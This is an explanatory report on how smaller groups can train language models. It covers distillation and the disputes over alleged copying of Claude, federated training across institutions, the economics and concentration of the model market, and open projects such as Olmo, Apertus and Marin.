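The last step uses the same arithmetic as pretraining. For a prompt *x* and a reply made of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same thing.

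Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper "student" models on the outputs of their own larger "teacher" models, and they have an advantage over outsiders. If the teacher assigns a probability of 70 per cent to one diagnosis and 30 per cent to another, its developer can train the student on both numbers. An outsider usually sees only the one diagnosis in the teacher's answer, and would have to repeat the question many times to estimate the probabilities.

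The student learns the teacher's manner quickly, and can learn its methods too if the replies include the reasoning. It learns much less about subjects that the prompts didn't cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested this on models with up to 13 billion parameters trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training examples. Those students were small and had weak base models, so the result may not hold for the far stronger base models that companies distil into today.

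The teacher model's safeguards may not transfer to the student model either. If the student is trained only on a thousand programming answers, its training data has no examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon.

When a student model only imitates a teacher model, the teacher's answers set the standard. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's argument that Chinese companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us", which is a fair description of pure imitation. But a group can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, or to invent tasks for it. The student can then find solutions that the teacher would never have written, provided the teacher can reliably grade them. This kind of distillation substitutes for the specialists and some of the environments, and the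 limit on the student is less obvious.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its rules through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

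| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

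According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced worked examples for a student model to imitate. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

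The three campaigns differed greatly in size. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, MiniMax got about 26 billion tokens, more than half the number used in all of the smaller Olmo 3 model's post-training. DeepSeek got about 300 million, less than 1 per cent of the Olmo figure. A modest number of grades or reasoning examples could still be useful, but DeepSeek can hardly have built a whole model on so little data.

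Later accusations involved much larger numbers. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Most of the copying involved models below Anthropic's best. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case that reached the company's Fable or Mythos class of models.

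The US government made the same accusation on 8 September in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) about Chinese developers' use of American models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

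A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models. An earlier Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press in September.

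The evidence that large-scale copying took place is fairly good. Anthropic says that it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to MiniMax's product plans, and that other companies saw the same activity on their own services. But Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these developers and supports export controls against China. Outsiders can't check the account data.

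The agencies' broader claim is weaker. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, released months earlier, although it might have used it for a later version. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that Anthropic's disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters across China's AI industry. A count of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but measuring how much its model gained would require training the same model with and without that data.

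People also disagree about what kind of wrong this is. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as being over where theft ends and standard practice begins. Using fraudulent accounts is hard to defend, but it is less clear whether training on a rival's output is wrong, since the leading developers who object to it trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

For a small group that follows the rules, the safest teacher is an open-weight model whose licence permits distillation. This teacher is weaker than the ones used by companies that cheat, and the group's model may resemble the many others distilled from it.

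### Closing the route

Anthropic first looked for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving from coordinated accounts. It also checked the identities of students, security researchers and start-ups more carefully, because fraudsters had often posed as them. The US agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful.

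In October Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that they reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The new measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, which the model writes before its answer (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A student model can still be trained on the answers, but it learns less about how to reach them. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and put the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent (杨, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, 2026).

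These are early figures from the company itself, and it can only count the distillation it detects. Even a large cut may leave a lot of distillation. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 per cent, 15 million would remain, almost as many as the February disclosure reported for all three developers combined. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct requests.

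Defences against distillation can also harm honest outsiders. A university team that sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model can look like a distiller. If the developer secretly worsens the model's answers, the team may unknowingly publish false results.

### Records that have to stay where they are

Small groups sometimes hold data that the largest companies can't get. Hospitals have patient records, manufacturers have logs of failed parts, and national laboratories have secret experimental results. A single institution often has too few records to train a good model, and the law or its own rules may forbid sharing them.

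Federated training lets several institutions train one model while each keeps its records. A central server sends every site a copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on its own data and sends back the changed parameters, and the server combines them, usually by taking an average:

new parameters = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ.

Here *wₖ* stands for the parameters from site *k*, *nₖ* for its number of records and *n* for the total. If three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, their parameters get weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent in the average. The server sends out the result and the process repeats.

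*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports two large trials in the United States. In one, researchers at four government supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on chemistry problems, using more than 1,700 GPUs. Each site had a different kind of problem, as real laboratories have different specialities. After eight rounds, the loss on test questions had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37. If the researchers measured loss in the usual way, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 25 to 69 per cent. The shared model also did better than any model a site had trained alone. That comparison doesn't show how much better a model might have done with all the data in one place.

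The other trial linked the Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratories. They first continued the pretraining of Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers, divided equally among the sites. Once that worked, they used the same system on classified machines to train models on private data from all three laboratories. Both projects added knowledge that Meta didn't have, but they didn't create a new lineage because they started from Meta's models.

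Records kept in place can still leak information. The parameters that a site sends back depend on its data, and an attacker can sometimes use them to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, or even reconstruct part of it. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result, normally by adding random noise, which also makes the model less accurate. Kotevska and colleagues say that newer methods that reduce this loss are still unproven on the largest models.

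In hospitals and companies, the slowest part of these projects tends to be getting signed contracts and legal approval from every institution, rather than getting enough computing power. Researchers also often need data that other people are responsible for, and those people take on the risk of a leak but may get little credit if the model works. Kotevska and colleagues found that who shares data often depends on personal relationships, whatever the official policy is.

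## Does the model market favour a few producers?

A group that has found chips and data still has to pay for them, and most developers hope to do so by selling access to the finished model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain why only a few may succeed, looking at the cost of making a model and at the cloud companies that own the computers. Prices and market shares since then support some parts of their argument much better than others.

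### One large bill and many cheap copies

A developer pays for pretraining once, however many people use the model, so economists call it a fixed cost. Adapting the model to a new field, such as medicine or law, adds a smaller fixed cost. After that, each answer costs only the computing needed to produce it:

average cost per token = F/Q + c,

where *F* is the fixed cost, *Q* the number of tokens sold and *c* the cost of serving one token. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to make and $1 per million tokens to serve. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million. At 1,000 trillion the average falls to $2, and at 10,000 trillion to $1.10. The biggest seller can therefore undercut everyone else and still make a profit, and the lower price brings in more customers. One model can also write code, plan holidays and summarise contracts, so its developer can spread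 the same bill over many industries.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network would double the digging without delivering more water. In the example above, one developer can sell 1,000 trillion tokens at an average cost of $2 per million. If two developers each train a $1 billion model and split the customers, the average cost rises to $3 per million.

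The model market only partly fits this description, because the fixed cost is large but serving customers is expensive too. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so more than half of its revenue went on serving customers. Serving costs can also rise as a developer grows, as they did when Anthropic outgrew its long computing contracts.

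The textbook case also assumes that every firm sells the same product, but buyers don't treat models as interchangeable. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study for the European think tank cep, cite a survey in which Claude had 42 per cent of the market for code generation and OpenAI had 21 per cent. They consider Google's Gemini stronger on long documents and images. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that no single model dominated every use. Customers with different needs can support several expensive models, so the costs suggest a market with a handful of firms rather than one.

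The size of that handful depends on whether sales grow faster than costs. A rough upper limit is

number of developers ≤ industry gross profit ÷ fixed cost per developer,

with both amounts covering one generation of models. If customers' payments leave $40 billion after serving costs, and each developer must spend $5 billion to keep up, there is room for eight. If gross profit then doubles while the cost of keeping up quadruples, there is room for four. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, but they say it is unclear whether costs or profits will grow faster.

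Anthropic's sales have recently grown faster than its spending on compute. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects the revenue figures that companies announced when they raised money. Anthropic's annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from above $5 billion in August 2025 to above $47 billion in May 2026. That is roughly a ninefold rise in nine months, while Josh You of Epoch AI put the growth in its compute spending at about fourfold a year. Anthropic probably took some of those sales from competitors, so the market as a whole has probably grown more slowly.

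### How much a newcomer has to sell

Consider a small company that spends $10 million on a model, which is about what the 72-billion-parameter run priced earlier might cost with its exploratory work included. The company charges $2 per million tokens and has half of that left after paying for the computing. Each million tokens therefore brings in $1 towards the $10 million:

tokens to break even = training cost ÷ (price per token × margin) = 10 trillion.

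It has to sell them before its customers switch to a better or cheaper model. The table shows how the task changes with the price and with how long the model stays competitive.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens to break even | Daily sales if the model lasts 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 trillion | 11 billion | 5.5 billion | 2.7 billion |
| $2 | 10 trillion | 55 billion | 27 billion | 14 billion |
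| $0.50 | 40 trillion | 220 billion | 110 billion | 55 billion |
| $0.10 | 200 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 550 billion | 270 billion |

At a price of $2 and a model life of one year, the company needs about 14 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens every day. Küsters and Kullas cite a study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. The company would have to sell about a tenth of that amount over the year. OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the world's usage, so enough customers exist, but an unknown company has to find them within months.

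The table also assumes a 50 per cent margin at every price, which is somewhat higher than PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic. In a price war, the margin usually shrinks because the price falls while the chips cost the same. If serving a million tokens still costs $1 and competitors force the price down from $2 to $1.50, the company earns half as much on each token and must sell 20 trillion tokens to get its money back. At $1.10 it must sell 100 trillion, and at $1 it never gets its money back.

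*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices for mid-range models halve about every 1.55 years, although the fitted curve explains less than a third of the variation. If the newcomer's price follows that curve from $2 and its serving cost stays at $1, its margin disappears after about 19 months. At a steady pace of sales, it would need to sell about 23 trillion tokens by then. Better software might cut its serving cost just as quickly, in which case about 14 trillion would be enough.

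Developers can partly escape this by improving their models. In a talk on the same research as the Demirer paper, Fradkin (2025) reported that the average price customers paid had stayed fairly flat even though the price of a given level of capability had fallen, presumably because buyers kept moving to better models. A developer that releases a better model every few months may be able to keep charging $2, but it has to pay for training each time.

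A general slowdown in AI progress would keep models competitive for longer, making it easier for a newcomer to break even. But it might not help newcomers overall: Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fears that a slowdown would consolidate the leading companies' power just as others are trying to catch up.

### More developers and lower prices

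New developers still entered the market. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

The OECD's figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and records what each one costs to use. The OECD combined each model's results on common benchmarks into a single quality score and found the cheapest model at each level of quality. It calls these models the economic frontier. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months.

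The OECD also calculated a price index that adjusts for quality, so it falls when customers get a better model for the same money. The index fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Du similarly estimates that prices for the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years.

These are good signs for buyers, but they don't mean that there are eight frontier developers, because a company can reach the economic frontier with a modest model that is the cheapest of its quality. Some of the 47 producers may also have started from another company's base model, so the number of separate lineages may be smaller. Artificial Analysis may have become more thorough over the same period, which would exaggerate the growth in the count. Cheaper tokens don't always mean smaller bills, because AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do.

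The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to get. Du estimates concentration using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. On Du's figures, the index for the language model market fell from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to 2,086 at the start of 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and the four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95 to 81 per cent. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months.

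Du classes the market as moderately concentrated on its latest score, but uses the old threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market. US authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023. The paper's main datasets record prices and models rather than sales, so its market shares are less certain than its prices. The shares are still consistent with the OECD's description of a market that has become less concentrated but remains dominated by a few producers.

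### Why low prices can keep newcomers out

If two firms sell the same product and either could serve the whole market, each gains by charging slightly less than the other, until the price is barely above the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this extreme case of price competition Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought in late 2024 that the leading developers were close to it. People preferred an answer from the top-ranked model to one from the second-ranked only about 55 per cent of the time, and many observers believed that prices barely covered serving costs.

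At such prices nobody earns back the cost of training. An established developer may keep selling anyway, because it can't recover that money by leaving the market, and any price above the serving cost is better than no sale. A newcomer hasn't yet spent its $10 million, and before it does, it has to predict the price after it enters, when the established firms may cut theirs again. Fierce competition can therefore leave a market with fewer firms than mild competition would, and a regulator who looked only at prices could easily miss this.

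A newcomer may also gain little by undercutting rivals. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, so a 10 per cent price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10 per cent. Revenue hardly changes, but the seller has to serve more tokens. If a seller charges $2 for tokens that cost $1 to serve, such a cut reduces gross profit by roughly a tenth. The estimate is preliminary, and demand may respond more strongly over several years.

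Open-weight models make it harder still for newcomers to make money. Demirer and colleagues find that these models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, partly because any company with chips can download an open model and sell access to it. A newcomer whose model is no better than the free ones can charge little more than the cost of computing. Korinek and Vipra describe Meta's decision to give away its Llama models as competition pushing the price to zero. Meta could afford this because its revenue comes from advertising.

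Yet many customers don't buy the cheapest model. The newsletter writer whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, quotes the same economists' finding that open models consistently had less than 30 per cent of token usage. Küsters and Kullas cite another study of OpenRouter, which found that closed models had 80 per cent of usage at six times the price. Some customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. The study estimated the lost savings at $24.8 billion for 2025. That estimate depends on the benchmarks capturing everything customers cared about. A hospital, for example, might reasonably pay extra for reliability or for someone to call when the service fails.

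Customers' habits also favour established developers. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were using several models, but most still did the bulk of their work with one. This loyalty makes it harder for a newcomer to sell its first 10 trillion tokens.

Organisations that don't need to sell access to their models, such as a university with a grant or a laboratory that wants a model for its own scientists, can ignore most of these market pressures. The pressures are greatest for a small company with a general-purpose model and no other source of income.

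### A contestable oligopoly, or the stage before consolidation?

A market with few firms can still be competitive if newcomers can realistically challenge them. Korinek and Vipra's best example was Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok-2 model was among the top three within 17 months of the company's founding. They took this as proof that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

Leading positions have changed hands repeatedly. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and they had to revise the paper. Küsters and Kullas had expected a "winner-takes-most" market in early 2024 and now say that competition among models has been much stronger than they predicted. OpenAI has even lost its lead in sales, if the announced figures are comparable. Its revenue of about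 $2 billion a month in March 2026 came to $24 billion a year, around half of Anthropic's run rate in May. (Peterson warns that companies may count sales through cloud partners differently.)

High profits don't last long either. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at 55 cents for the same amount. Du infers that most of OpenAI's price reflected market power rather than cost. Even if DeepSeek was selling at a loss, customers had a cheaper alternative within months.

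The opposing view is that falling prices and many new entrants are normal before a market consolidates. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. When the losses became unsustainable, most of them left, and the few that remained began to earn monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. The same prices and entry would be expected in a healthy market and in one about to tip, so the OECD's figures can't distinguish between the two.

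Some of the forces that let a few firms dominate platform markets are weaker in AI. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Developers learn from their users' data, although Korinek and Vipra think this isn't the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm with less data can catch up if each additional record adds little.

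AI may also have a feedback loop that the platforms lacked. A developer can use its best internal model to write code and run research for the next one. Korinek and Vipra argue that the developer with the best model could then improve faster than its competitors and eventually leave them behind, unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly. A developer would benefit even if it kept the model private for only a few months. Such a feedback loop would also make past turnover among the leaders a poor guide to the future.

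Investors seem to expect lasting profits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Peterson worked backwards from valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic to the revenue that would justify them. If investors want a 15 per cent annual return and the companies eventually keep 25 per cent of revenue as cash, OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $1.32 trillion in ten years and Anthropic about $1.47 trillion. With a 10 per cent return and a 40 per cent cash margin, the figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion.

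In the first case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. That is hard to reconcile with a market in which a model stays at the economic frontier for a few months. Investors may be wrong, they may expect the market to consolidate, or they may be counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover.

Recent accounts don't yet show the profits expected in a market that has tipped towards a few producers. Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Its operating loss narrowed to $1.26 billion over nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, but the ratio of revenue to compute expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. About 11,900 large customers provided 74 per cent of revenue over the year to September, and many of its large customers reportedly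 have no long-term contract, so they could leave if a rival offered something better.

For now the evidence favours a contestable oligopoly, though only rich challengers can contest it. xAI, one such challenger, had a billionaire founder and close ties to a social network. A company with $10 million can compete with the leaders' cheaper products or serve a neglected niche, but it has little prospect of challenging their best models.

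### The companies that own the computers

A vertically integrated company operates at several stages of production. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers and sells models. Integration can benefit customers, because separate firms would each add their own profit to the price. It can also lead to foreclosure, in which a company denies its rivals something they need or offers it only on worse terms.

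The markets for AI chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models. Küsters and Kullas put NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at between 80 and 92 per cent, depending on how it is measured. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63 per cent of the cloud market in mid-2025. The OECD cites 74 per cent for 2023, but the two sources may define the market differently, so the difference isn't good evidence that the companies' share fell.

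Amazon's relationship with Anthropic shows how close these ties can be. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and cloud services, and sells Claude to its own business customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that cloud companies are best placed to gain from AI because demand for models brings them business and they can absorb short-term losses.

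Companies that sell chips or cloud computing sometimes invest in their customers, and some of the money comes back to them as sales. Much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI took the form of credits for Microsoft's cloud, and NVIDIA has invested in companies that then bought its chips. A newcomer without such a partner has to raise cash to buy the same computing.

The worst fears about foreclosure haven't come true for the largest developers. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI. By late 2025 OpenAI had signed a large contract with Oracle, and Microsoft was adding Claude to its own products. A developer that spends billions can make cloud companies compete for its business, but a small one can't. However, the big cloud companies' investments helped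 create the market for renting chips by the hour, which small developers need.

Even xAI, the prime example of a successful challenger, now rents data centres to Anthropic under a contract that runs until May 2029, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Control over distribution could matter as much as control over chips. A newcomer with an excellent model could still lose to one already installed on users' phones. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta for barring rival AI providers from WhatsApp's business tools while keeping its own assistant on the app. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) similarly argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build AI applications.

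### If the boom ends in a bust

A financial crash could determine whether a few producers dominate the model market sooner than competition would. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report from late November, after two weeks of volatile stock prices and turmoil on NVIDIA's board. According to the report, a bust was expected to hurt the US economy, but economists disagreed about how badly.

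Developers are vulnerable to a fall in sales because their costs are fixed. If customers cut their spending, a developer with long computing contracts still has to pay for chips it no longer needs. It would then make sense for that developer to sell tokens at any price above the remaining cost of serving them, which would push prices down for everyone else. Smaller developers could fail even if their own finances were sound, because the venture capital investors they depend on would probably cut funding too.

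In a Brookings Institution article, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like that of the American railways, unless regulators act first. The panic of 1873 bankrupted more than a hundred railways and started a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). AI companies have already combined without a crash. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a struggling developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying competitive helped cause this deal and two similar ones.

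The outcome depends on which companies still have money. Küsters and Kullas report the argument that the largest technology companies were paying for their data centres out of strong profits, unlike the indebted firms of the dot-com boom. If so, they would be the natural buyers. By June 2026 that was less clear. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that the industry had come to rely on complex and opaque borrowing, after years in which Big Tech had paid for most of the construction from its own revenue.

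Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects different winners. After the fibre-optic crash at the end of the 1990s boom, new owners could buy networks for far less than they had cost to build, and he suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could do the same with AI's physical assets. This is compatible with Wheeler's warning, because Microsoft or Google might buy a failed developer for its staff and customers while a pension fund buys its data centre.

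For small groups, the sale of the data centres may matter more. A fund that owns an idle data centre has to take whatever tenants it can find. Rents would fall, and the $10 million model might cost half as much to train. These bargains wouldn't last as long as those on fibre, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while fibre stays useful for decades.

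## What can small groups train today?

Universities and non-profits, which can ignore most of these market pressures, have trained several large models in the past two years. One of the groups has a full-time staff of ten. The largest models were trained on chips that somebody else paid for. These university and non-profit models are good enough for research and many practical jobs, but they are roughly a year or more behind the best commercial models.

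### One rented machine, or someone else's base model

One person can now train a simple chatbot in an afternoon. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every step from the tokenizer to a web page for chatting with the model. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy reported training a model that beat GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, in just over three hours on eight H100 GPUs, for about $73. Training GPT-2 originally took OpenAI a week and cost about $43,000.

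According to Willison, the first version of nanochat, from late 2025, had about 561 million parameters and needed twelve hours of training to do slightly better than GPT-2. By 5 February 2026, the time on nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* had fallen to 2.76 hours. A model like GPT-2 writes fluent paragraphs but gets too many facts wrong to be used as an assistant. It is useful for teaching, and for testing an idea cheaply before trying it on a larger model.

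A group that wants a useful product will usually start from an open-weight model. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes how a startup applied reinforcement learning to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, using tasks from finance, law, consulting and operations. No automatic test can mark a legal chronology or an investment memo, so the company had to design a separate scoring method for each task.

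The new model beat GLM-5.3 Flash by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. On a set of office tasks written by the startup, it scored within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Claude. The startup had trained its model for the same kind of work, so this comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. The 4.1 points are a better guide to what the startup added. The rest of the model's ability came from Z.ai, which spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

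### Olmo and Apertus

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and a group of Swiss universities have each pretrained models from scratch and published the data and parameters. Ettinger and colleagues report that Ai2's 32B Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, including nine days of post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $2.75 million. They then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

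These figures leave out most of the research. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort, close to the share at companies that have disclosed their spending. If that share held for Olmo 3, the whole project would have used about $15 million of computing.

Olmo 3.1 is competitive with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a 2025 open-weight model of the same size that was trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo scored higher than Qwen on a mathematics competition (78 to 71), but lower on programming (83 to 90) and graduate-level science questions (58 to 67).

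The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, trained Apertus on a public machine called Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the cost formula, this took nearly six times as much computation as Olmo 3, worth about $14 million. But when Ettinger and colleagues tested the original Apertus, it scored 36 on a set of mathematics problems and 70 on a broad test of knowledge, while Olmo 3.1 scored 96 and 86.

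The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus. The Olmo team chose the tests, which barely measure ability in the smaller languages Apertus was built to serve, and compared a model trained to reason at length with one that wasn't. But the large gap in mathematics suggests that extra pretraining helps little if the post-training is weak. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site lists reasoning among the additions in the current version, Apertus 1.5. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads and some real uses, but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still make the model less competitive.

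Open projects generally have trouble with post-training. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, left Ai2 in 2026 and wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and "falling further behind". Ai2 released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models in October, but its news from September to November includes no successor to the 32B model.

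### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

The Marin project began at Stanford University in 2024 and is now part of Open Athena, an American non-profit. It publishes its code, data choices and failed experiments as it works. Marin trained its first model, with 8 billion parameters, on chips lent by Google. It trained the second, with 32 billion, on chips that Google could take back at any moment, and the project's only full-time employee had to manage repeated jumps in the loss during training. Marin has since grown to ten full-time staff, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

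The largest run started in August 2026. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active on any token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, and his wife Lori donated the computing. A run of this size would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per H100-hour, though this one used 768 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips at the cloud company CoreWeave.

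*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks early. The team had used runs 300 times smaller to forecast the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. They published the forecast first so that nobody could pick a more flattering target afterwards. Two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching its predictions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the final score met the forecast, because the team later changed the mix of data and introduced longer documents. Marin's two previous large runs are better evidence that the forecasting method works, since both ended within 1 per cent of their predicted loss.

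The deadline influenced much of the design. The chips were available from mid-July until December. Dial divides this period into about 25 days of preparation, 80 of training and 15 in reserve. Each week the engineers had to decide whether to keep making the software faster or start the run. Their main improvement was to put different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that held the experts it needed. Wojdyla (2026) reports in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that this made room for about 50 per cent more parameters without raising the number active per token. The run reached 21.5 per cent utilisation. The system skipped 3.4 per cent of the assignments of tokens to experts because too many tokens needed the same expert.

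Before launch, the team trained four small models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), training them took about 1 per cent as much computation as the main run and exposed a fault that could have made the large model's training diverge. Dial describes another fault that occurred about once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten. Ten people can find such faults if they have a month on the hardware and check many graphs.

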